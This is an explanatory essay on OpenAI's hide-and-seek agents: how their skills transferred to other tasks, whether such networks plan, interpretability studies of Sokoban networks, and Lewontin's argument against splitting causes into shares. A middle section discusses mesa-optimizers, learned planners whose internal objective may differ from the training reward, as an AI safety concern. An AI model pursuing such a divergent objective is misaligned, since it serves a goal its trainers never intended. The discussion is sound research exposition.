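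### Five tests outside the game

Baker and colleagues tested their agents in a similar way. They designed five single-player tasks with the same kinds of objects and the same actions as hide-and-seek, and compared three starting points: a network trained in hide-and-seek, a network trained on a novelty reward, and a network with random settings. In four of the tasks, they then trained each network further on the new task. They measured how fast each network learned and how well it finally performed.

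| Test | What the agent has to do | How hide-and-seek training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide left or right behind walls, then report how many went left | Slightly worse than novelty training |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in a hidden order, using ramps to cross between rooms without doors | Slightly better than both |
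| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a fixed cylinder with three long boxes and five square ones | Same final score as a random start, but slightly slower to learn |

Object counting is a test of object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight. The agent can't move, and it has to answer long after the last box disappears. For this test, the researchers froze the network and trained only a small new part to read the answer from the network's memory, so the score depends on what the memory already held. If each box is equally likely to go either way, an agent that always answers "three" is right 31% of the time.

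Sequential lock rewards memory in a different way. Each box locks only when its turn comes, so the agent has to find the order by trial and error. An agent that chose at random among the unlocked boxes would fail an average of six times before finishing, compared with three times for an agent that remembered which boxes it had already tried at each stage.

Coming first on three tests out of five is weak evidence that hide-and-seek is the best starting point, because this would happen on at least three tests about 21% of the time even if all three starting points were equally good. The learning curves are better evidence, but they come from only three training runs per test, or six for the blueprint task, where results varied more. Baker and colleagues say the differences are not drastic.

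Shelter construction is the most surprising failure, because the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters and still had no advantage over a network trained from scratch.

### How the scores changed from phase to phase

The researchers also ran the tests on a copy of the network from each of the six phases. If the growing list of strategies reflected growing general skill, later copies should have done better.

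The agents improved most clearly in the lock and return task, where scores rose with every phase. Agents from phase 6 did 20% better than agents from phase 1. Baker and colleagues conclude that the agents' memory improved during training.

Copies of the agents from every phase did about equally well on the two building tasks, including the copy from phase 1, which had learned to run and chase but not yet to use tools. What the agents learned about boxes in later phases didn't make them better builders in general.

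In object counting, the copy from phase 1 did much better than all the later ones, and better than the networks that had never played hide-and-seek. One possible reason for the decline is that agents running and chasing in the open must keep track of things that move in and out of view, while a hider in a closed fort has less need to. The network's memory is limited, and the space may have gone to something more useful during later training. Baker and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but they suspect that counting depends on something other than navigation and tool use.

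Even the improvement in lock and return is hard to attribute to the strategies. The copy from phase 6 had played far more games than the copy from phase 1, and all of those games involved finding a way around rooms and walls. To test whether practice alone explains the improvement, researchers could train agents for just as long in an arena without ramps, where they would probably stop at fort building, and give them the same test. If these agents also improved by 20%, the later strategies would not be needed to explain the improvement.

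### More hiders, ramps and boxes

The agents coped well with small changes to the game itself. Baker and colleagues put them, without further training, in games with four to six hiders instead of one to three, with three or four ramps instead of two, and with more boxes than usual. The hiders' score fell only gradually as the number of hiders or ramps grew, and hardly at all with extra boxes.

Some of the decline with more hiders would happen even if every hider played as well as before, because all of them lose points when one is seen. If each hider stays out of sight 95% of the time, independently of the others, three hiders are all hidden 86% of the time and six are all hidden 74% of the time. The average score per scoring step would then be 0.71 with three hiders and 0.47 with six.

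The score could also overstate the hiders' skill, because the seekers were in an unfamiliar game too, and if they played it badly, the hiders' job became easier. Matching the hiders against seekers that had trained with the larger numbers would be a stricter test. But the result rules out the possibility that the agents had merely memorized what to do with two ramps and a particular set of boxes. Their skill extended to a larger game of the same kind, but mostly not beyond that.

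### Why did so little carry over?

Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were "entangled and difficult to fine-tune." A hider learns to drag a box while the preparation clock is running, the seekers are frozen and its teammates are nearby. Nothing in training requires the network to store "how to move a box" separately from those conditions. The researchers suggest that the three successes came from reusing the network's general way of representing objects and places, and that the other two tests would have required it to reuse whole skills. OpenAI says in its announcement that the agents have a latent skill for building shelters but can't apply it elsewhere even after a little extra training.

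The tests may have hidden part of the skill. Before each one, the researchers reset the network's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into actions. This would have erased any box-moving skill stored there. They also set the inputs about hiders and the preparation phase to zero, so a network that had learned to build during that phase no longer received the signal for it.

The shelter task may also have been too easy to learn from scratch. The agent loses 0.001 points at each step for every one of 100 rays from the walls that hits the cylinder. A box that blocks 20 rays therefore immediately reduces the penalty by 0.02 points per step, even if the rest of the shelter is missing. In hide-and-seek, a hider gets no such credit for a partial shelter while a seeker can still see the hider through a gap. With the shelter task's steady feedback, a random network may learn so quickly that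 earlier experience adds little.

A less generous reading is that the agents had no general building skill, only a collection of habits suited to one game. To help decide, researchers could leave the network's last layer unchanged, keep the preparation clock and present the cylinder to the network as a teammate that can't move. If the agents sheltered it straight away, they had the skill and the format of the original test concealed it. If they built a fort for themselves and left the cylinder outside, habits would be the better explanation.

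OpenAI expects agents trained in more varied environments to develop skills that carry over better. DeepMind's XLand agents give this some support. They trained on a huge range of games and could play versions of hide-and-seek they had not encountered before.

### Strategies can grow without a planner

A network could have narrow skills and still plan within its own game. AI safety researchers are interested in such networks because a system that searches for ways to reach a goal might find one that nobody foresaw.

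*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a particular case of this. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer because it searches through network settings for ones that earn more reward. If training produces a network that does its own search, that network is a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the reward. For instance, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might end up seeking red things, and would then walk past a blue door.

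Whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal workings, not its effects. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very effectively but isn't an optimizer, because its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do so.

The same could be true of the hiders. Training tried small changes to the network over hundreds of millions of games and kept the ones that increased reward. This could produce a set of rules such as "if the clock is running and a loose ramp is in view, grab it." A network of such rules would go through the same six phases as a network that predicted a seeker would climb the ramp and acted to prevent it. So we couldn't tell which kind of network the agents had, even from a perfect record of the phases.

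The slow pace of discovery suggests that the agents found new uses for objects mostly by trial and error during training. An agent that could work out such uses in its head might have found surfing within a few games instead of about 270 million. However, planning requires knowing something about what each action will do, so an agent that had never ridden a box could not plan to ride one. The seekers may have planned with the actions they knew and discovered others by chance.

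The network's design doesn't settle whether the agents learned to plan either. The network makes one pass through a few layers at each step, which leaves little room for search within a step. Its memory could in principle let it work on a plan over many steps. But training adjusted that memory using stretches of only ten steps, so the network had no direct way to learn that something stored at step 5 was useful at step 60. This would make long plans harder to learn, though perhaps not impossible.

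### A network that learned to plan on its own

Researchers have examined the internals of a network that plays a different game, Sokoban. The player pushes boxes around a grid with walls until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned Sokoban from 250 million steps of play, with no opponent and no built-in planning procedure or model of what each move does. They would count the network as planning if it formed sequences of possible future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on the result.

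They first looked for plans with *probes*, simple classifiers that predict one fact from a network's internal numbers. In each layer, the Sokoban network keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. One probe used them to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto that square, if ever. Another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve the puzzle. Probes given the network's numbers did far better than probes given the board, so the network must have contained information about its own future moves.

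The researchers then drew these predictions on the board as arrows and watched them change. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some cases the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the predictions became more accurate during the pause, although nothing on the board had moved.

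Finally, they changed the plan to see whether the behavior would follow. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the player normally took the short one. For a square at position $(x,y)$, they replaced the network's numbers $g_{x,y}$ with

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the pattern that the probe had learned to associate with prediction $k$, such as "never" or "down." They added "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. In the network's last layer, this made the player walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% when they added random patterns of similar size. It made the player push a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 4.1%.

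This last step matters most because a probe might pick up information that the network never uses. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it rests largely on selected examples. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a second game and a second type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organization, studied similar Sokoban networks in more detail. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network had a plan that predicted actions about 50 steps ahead. The player also paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced how the network's weights build the plan.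 Some weights extend a route by one square at a time. If a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it, which lets another route replace it. The researchers found the same mechanism in four more networks trained separately.

The 2025 study concludes that mesa-optimizers that act toward goals exist and that this network is one. The evidence that the network searches is very good. It is more debatable whether it also has an explicit objective, as Hubinger and colleagues require. The researchers identify the objective with the strength of the signals along each route, which resemble estimates of how good each move is. But those signals don't match the reward, because training subtracted 0.1 points for every step and the signals don't account for a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route joins up first.

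Sokoban is therefore a case of planning without a rival. Humphrey thought that an opponent who reacts makes looking ahead worthwhile in a way that practical problems mostly don't. But a box puzzle in which mistakes are permanent was evidently enough for the network to learn to plan. Sokoban is a much harsher practical problem than fishing for termites, though, and nobody trained the same network against an opponent to see whether it would plan more. Bush and colleagues cite earlier evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network, so planning isn't limited to solitary puzzles.

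### What a test on hide-and-seek agents would need

The Sokoban method doesn't require a single-player game, but the hide-and-seek network would be harder to read. The Sokoban network has a separate place in its memory for each square, so the researchers knew where to look for a plan about that square. The hide-and-seek network averages all its observations into one summary before passing it to its memory, which is a single list of 256 numbers. A probe would have to learn, for example, to read from that list where a given box will be at the end of the preparation phase.

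The predictions would also have to be hard to make from the scene alone. Hiders in the last phase lock almost everything, so a probe's correct prediction that a loose ramp will soon be locked is very little evidence of a plan. A better arena would have two equally good rooms to hide in. If a probe of the network could predict which room a hider would choose before it moved, and a probe given only the scene could not, the network would contain something like an intention.

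Researchers could then alter the memory to favor the other room and see whether the hider carried out the whole job there, including fetching a different box for a different door. If the hider only turned toward the other room and then carried on as before, they would have changed only its next action, not a plan.

Thinking time is easier to test. The researchers could hold the hiders still for ten steps at the start, with the preparation clock stopped, and check whether they built better forts afterward. They would need to let the hiders look around first, because hiders who looked around during the pause would gain information as well as time to plan.

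Unlike Sokoban, hide-and-seek has an opponent, so a test for planning should also check whether the hider represents what the seeker could do next. If researchers moved a loose ramp closer to a half-built fort, a planning hider's predicted actions should change before it lost any points, and they should change less if the ramp was already locked.

Running these tests on copies of the agents from all six phases would show whether signs of planning increased as the agents gained strategies. If the signs were absent in phase 1 and became stronger with each new counter-strategy, the contest probably favored search. If they were equally strong throughout, or never appeared, the agents learned new strategies without planning more.

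Some of this work could now be automated. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI research agents the Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans, without giving them the 2025 paper or web access. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 75.8% of the paper's 11 main findings. That figure may be too high, because the paper may have been in the models' training data. The agents did best at finding the probes and worse at changing the network's plans, and they did not discover that the network searches from both ends.

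## Can the growth be divided into a social and an environmental share?

Whether the agents gained only strategies or also learned to plan, there may be no single answer to how much of the gain came from the opponents and how much from the physical world. Suppose researchers could score the complexity of behavior with one number and trained agents under four conditions. The scores below are invented.

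| | No opponent | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Poor world | 1 | 2 |
| Rich world | 2 | 6 |

Together, the opponent and the rich world add 5 points. If the researchers start from the poor, empty world and introduce the opponent first, the opponent adds 1 point and the rich world then adds 4. If they introduce the rich world first, it adds 1 and the opponent adds 4. One way to settle the matter is to average the two orders, which gives the opponent

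$$\frac{(2-1)+(6-2)}{2}=2.5$$

The rich world also gets 2.5, so the growth splits evenly. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It is a sensible way to divide a bill, but here it hides how little either factor achieves alone. If each had scored 3.5 by itself instead of 2, the split would still be 2.5 each, even though either factor alone would then produce half the growth.

The table can't show whether competition magnifies what an environment offers, as Suarez and colleagues claim, or the environment magnifies the effect of competition. The opponent adds four times as much in the rich world as in the poor one, but the rich world also adds four times as much with an opponent as without one. In real results, too, the effect of one factor can depend on another. In the arenas that Baker and colleagues compared, walls added two phases or four, depending on the team sizes.

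### Why shares of variation are not shares of causation

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the classic argument against dividing up causes in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), during a dispute over how much of a human trait to credit to genes and how much to environment. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, he wrote, we can count the bricks each has laid. But if one prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick.

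Scientists often try to avoid the problem by dividing up the variation between cases instead. For simulated agents, this method, the analysis of variance, would split each result as follows:

$$\text{score}-\text{average}=\text{world effect}+\text{opponent effect}+\text{interaction}+\text{chance}$$

The variance is the average squared distance from the average score. If a quarter of the training runs fall in each cell of the toy table, and chance doesn't affect the scores, the world and the opponent each account for 42% of the variance and their interaction accounts for 15%.

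Lewontin objected that such shares depend on how much each factor happened to vary. Suppose that half the runs still have an opponent, but 90% now take place in the rich world. The scores in the table stay the same, but the opponent's share rises to 82% and the world's falls to 13%. If instead 90% of the runs have an opponent and half take place in the rich world, the opponent's share is 13% and the world's is 82%. OpenAI's comparison of arenas is an extreme case because every version had learning opponents. An analysis of variance would therefore give the opponents a share of zero, however much the agents needed them.

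A factor's share of the variance doesn't even predict how the variance will change when researchers hold that factor constant. With a quarter of the runs in each cell, the variance is about 3.7. Moving every run to the rich world removes one source of variation but raises the variance to 4, because half the scores are now 2 and half are 6.

Lewontin allowed one exception, which is when the effects of the opponent and the world simply add. The opponent then adds the same number of points in every world, so it doesn't matter which worlds the researchers sampled. But he warned against assuming this without evidence. In data on fruit fly larvae, for example, many genotypes changed rank in survival as the temperature changed, so the one that survived best at 16.5°C was not necessarily the best at 25.5°C.

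The balance can also depend on what researchers measure. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* compared primates by daily travel distance, a stand-in for the difficulty of foraging, and population density, a stand-in for social demands. The two had a similar influence on the size of the frontal pole, at the front of the brain. Density had a much weaker influence on the size of the whole brain, and no statistically significant influence on another prefrontal region. In hide-and-seek, a count of phases and a test of memory could likewise give different social and environmental shares.

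### What can still have an exact answer

The best reply to Lewontin is that particular changes still have well-defined effects. In the toy table, adding an opponent to the rich world raises the score by 4, whatever mix of runs the researchers choose. Lewontin would have agreed, because he wanted geneticists to study this kind of table, with an outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The philosopher Northcott, who extends Lewontin's critique, also rejects the analysis of variance as a measure of causal strength but argues that a better measure exists.

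If a detailed model represents how the causes work, researchers can change one cause, rerun the model and see what happens, even for events they can't repeat in nature. Researchers tried this with a model of human brain evolution to address the older dispute between ecological and social accounts of intelligence, and they expressed the results as percentages.

### The 60% figure for the human brain

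In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) modeled a population of females, each of whom divides her energy among growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A bigger brain can hold more skill, and skill brings in energy, but brain tissue uses a lot of energy. They took their figures for how much energy each tissue needs mainly from published measurements. They then searched for a pattern of growth that no rare mutant with a different pattern could outcompete.

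Individuals obtain energy through four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. Leaving out the food that mothers provide, an individual's efficiency is

$$e=\sum_{j=1}^{4}P_j\,\frac{c_j}{c_j+d_j}$$

Here $P_j$ is the proportion of challenges of type $j$, $c_j$ is the individual's competence, including any help from a partner, and $d_j$ is the difficulty. The difficulty of challenges from nature is fixed, while a rival's competence evolves.

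Suppose everyone has a competence of 3 and nature's difficulty is 1. An individual succeeds against nature 75% of the time and against a rival 50% of the time. A mutant with a competence of 6 succeeds 86% and 67% of the time. Once the mutation has spread, success against nature is still 86%, but success against rivals is back to 50%, and everyone has a larger brain to feed. This is Humphrey's ratchet with the brain's energy use included. In some runs of the model, such arms races made brain size cycle or ended in a collapse in which individuals stopped putting energy into brain growth and reproduced early.

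The mixture that best matched modern humans was 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups, and no competition between individuals. It predicted an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the real female average of about 1.3 kilograms.

In the model, 60% of the challenges that individuals faced were ecological and 30% were cooperative, but these percentages aren't shares of the growth of the human brain. Cooperative challenges made brains smaller in the model, because individuals could rely on a partner's skill, so they can't have caused 30% of the growth. With the same settings, ecological challenges alone produced brains of Neanderthal size, which are larger than ours.

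In the model, brains reached human size only when a demanding ecology was combined with weakly diminishing returns to learning, so that young individuals kept gaining efficiency as they acquired more skill. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture might sustain these returns by giving people more to learn from, although the model doesn't simulate culture. The four percentages don't include the returns to learning.

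The method may also have favored ecology. For nine of the settings, including how well skills work, the researchers chose values within plausible ranges that gave a good match to human growth when every challenge was ecological. They then added social challenges without changing those values. The best mixture might have been different if they had tuned the settings with social challenges present.

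McElreath (2018), in the commentary *Sizing up human brain evolution*, compared the method favorably with the usual correlations. He argued that physical laws are a better way to understand a racing car than plotting engine size against the car's mass and shape. But he noted that some predictions depend on details, such as exactly how skill turns into reproductive success, and that a model of humans alone has no clear bearing on other species.

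Later work changed the explanation more than the percentages. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, rebuilt the model to follow evolution step by step instead of calculating only where it ends. In this version, selection directly favors mature ovarian follicles, which determine fertility, rather than large brains. Under a demanding ecology, the growth patterns that produce more follicles also tend to produce larger brains. This result follows partly from the model's assumptions that survival is constant and fertility depends only on the follicles. Brain size can also collapse if the ancestors have small bodies, even under the conditions that otherwise produce human-sized brains.

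In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) acknowledge several limits of their model. Three of its 26 parameters set the mixture of challenges, and the researchers chose those three values by searching for the best fit to adult brains and bodies. They know of few data on how early humans divided their time, so the mixture is hard to test. Some of the predicted histories also clash with the fossils. For example, the predicted brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before it settles at a realistic size. The researchers call the model's answer relatively uncertain because it is the only such model so far. A run now takes minutes instead of days, so it has become practical to compare the model with rivals.

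The model supports the reply to Lewontin in one respect, because researchers can change a cause in it and observe a definite effect. But it doesn't divide the brain's growth into shares.

### Three questions in place of one

For hide-and-seek, it is more useful to ask what creates the need for a new strategy, what limits the possible solutions, and what sets the order and speed of learning. The answers don't have to add up to 100%. In box surfing, for example, the hiders created the need by locking the ramps, the simulator's physics made a solution possible, and the long delay was probably because seekers rarely completed the whole sequence by chance.

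Opponents and the physical world can each create demands and limit what agents can do. In hide-and-seek, opponents usually create the demands, but a food supply that runs out could also create one. Physics limits what seekers can do with a box, and hiders can limit it further by locking the box.

In the game with reappearing food, learning speed changed while the demand and the solution stayed the same. Baker and colleagues report that the hiders needed about 15 billion samples of experience to learn to enclose the food's square when it was a sixth as wide as the arena, and about 45 billion when it was a fifth as wide.

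Giving each agent its own lock, instead of having teammates share locks, could also drastically increase the amount of experience the agents needed. This is a little surprising, because teammates can't accidentally release an individual lock. Designers can also speed up learning. VACL did this by choosing where the seeker and the ramp started.

### An earlier experiment with digital parasites

Biologists have run much of the experiment that hide-and-seek lacks, using computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) studied host programs that earned resources by performing any of nine logic functions. A parasite program could infect a host if the two shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's computing time. The researchers measured a function's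 complexity by the minimum number of basic operations it needs, from one to five. More complex functions earned no extra resources.

Seventeen of the 50 host populations with parasites evolved the hardest function, compared with none of the 50 without parasites. To find out whether the parasites had to keep evolving, the researchers ran two other versions. In one, they kept the mix of parasites fixed as it was halfway through an earlier run. In the other, they replayed the changing mix from the earlier run, regardless of what the new hosts did. Hosts in both versions became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could respond to them.

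The replay result is harder to interpret than the frozen one. The hosts drove the replayed parasites extinct in 30 runs, compared with 12 when the parasites were evolving, so some hosts may have stayed simple because they had no parasites left. Only three of the 49 frozen populations died out, so the frozen result is better evidence that a live response matters.

An opponent that adapts isn't always enough to make hosts more complex, though. In a further test, the researchers kept only one successful mutant at each step, first a host that resisted the parasite, then a parasite that could infect that host, and so on. These hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites. Zaman and colleagues explain that whole populations of parasites retained the ability to attack earlier kinds of host, so hosts had to evolve new functions instead of returning to old ones. A single parasite was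 under little selection pressure to keep that ability.

A different environment could also replace the parasites. In an earlier study with the same software, harder functions earned larger rewards, and 23 of 50 populations learned the hardest one without any parasites. These results fill three cells of a table like the invented one: 0 of 50 with neither factor, 17 with parasites alone and 23 with graded rewards alone. Nobody reported the fourth cell, with both factors, and the earlier study's settings may have differed in other ways.

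Experiments with living viruses mostly measure how fast the viruses evolve. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* describes an experiment by Paterson and colleagues in which viruses' genes changed faster when their host bacteria could also evolve than when the viruses were given the same ancestral bacteria every time. *Ongoing Phenotypic and Genomic Changes in Experimental Coevolution of RNA Bacteriophage Qβ* reports a 3.4-fold difference in another virus. But faster genetic change doesn't necessarily bring new abilities.

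### Five kinds of opponent in two worlds

A similar experiment on hide-and-seek could train only the seekers and vary what they have to find. Ramp use and box surfing, the two clearest cases of tool use, are both seeker strategies. Whatever the target, seekers would earn a point for each step with it in view and lose a point for each step without it.

The rich world would have random walls and the poor world none. Both would need the same boxes, ramps and locks, because a world without ramps would rule out ramp use before training began. In each world, separate groups of seekers would each face one of five opponents.

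| Opponent | What the seekers face | What it would mean if they learned as well as against learning hiders |
|---|---|---|
| None | An object in a closed shelter, with loose ramps nearby | A physical obstacle is enough |
| Scripted | A hider that follows fixed rules, such as running away and blocking the nearest gap | The opponent may have to react, but it doesn't have to learn |
| Frozen | Copies of hiders that had learned ramp defense | Seekers can start with a hard problem that earlier hiders discovered |
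| Replayed | Copies of hiders from throughout an earlier run, in their original order | The hiders don't have to respond to these particular seekers |
| Learning | Hiders that train at the same time | This is the standard for comparison |

Someone who has never seen OpenAI's results should design the shelter and write the script, so that neither is based on what the original hiders discovered. The saved hiders should come from runs in both worlds, and the seekers in each world should play against both sets. A difference between the worlds would then be less likely to result from one world's seekers facing better hiders.

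Saving the hiders keeps their strategies available, but the replay can still move on to later hiders too soon. If the new seekers haven't discovered surfing by the time the replay reaches hiders that lock every box, they will have missed the chance to learn it. The researchers could instead introduce the next hiders once the seekers reach a certain score. The replay would then depend on the seekers' progress, so this version should be run alongside the original replay as an additional condition.

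Each combination would need many runs because luck affects which strategies agents find. Twenty runs per combination would easily distinguish a success rate of 25% from one of 100%, but not from one of 40%. Two worlds and five opponents make ten combinations, so the experiment would need 200 runs. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues gave a figure of 115 billion steps for all the phases. A run of that length would take their simulator about 17 hours on one graphics processor, so all 200 would take about 140 processor-days, plus the time to train the networks.

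The seekers' scores during training wouldn't be comparable, because finding a motionless object is easier than finding a skilled hider. All the trained seekers should therefore play the same hiders, saved from runs that none of the seekers took part in. The researchers should also count how often each group uses ramps and rides boxes.

The seekers trained against learning hiders also need to be tested against hiders from every stage of training, because they might cycle between strategies instead of steadily improving. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes how Nolfi and Floreano detected such cycling in predator and prey robots by testing the best robot of each generation against the best opponents of all generations. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) used a different training method and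 found that over 150,000 generations, later robots generally did better than earlier ones, even against opponents from generations after their own. If the seekers failed this test, training against learning hiders would have kept changing their behavior without making them more capable.

### How to read the results

Finding the simplest opponent that works as well as a learning one would show how much of an opponent the seekers need, and the answer could differ between strategies. Seekers might learn to use ramps with only a fixed shelter, but learn to surf only against hiders with frozen policies that lock the ramps far away. Surfing would then depend on a problem that hiders had created, but not on the hiders continuing to learn.

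If seekers learned to surf against replayed hiders but not against frozen ones, they would need the easier problems first. If they learned it only against hiders that were still learning, the hiders' response to the seekers' progress would probably matter. The replay that advances only when seekers reach a certain score could test this. If it worked as well as live hiders, adjusting the timing would be enough, and the hiders wouldn't have to invent anything new in response to these seekers.

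If the seekers failed to learn surfing in the poor world, the researchers would need a follow-up test, because surfing might be useless there or just hard to find. They could start some games with a seeker already on a box beside the fort. If the seekers learned to surf from there and kept doing it when games began normally again, surfing was useful in the poor world but hard to find. If they stopped surfing even though they still could, it probably wasn't worth the effort in that world.

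Researchers could divide the growth into a social and an environmental share if the rich world added the same amount to the seekers' abilities with every kind of opponent. The two effects would then add, at least for these worlds and opponents. If the rich world helped much more with some opponents than with others, researchers would have to report the effect for each combination of world and opponent.
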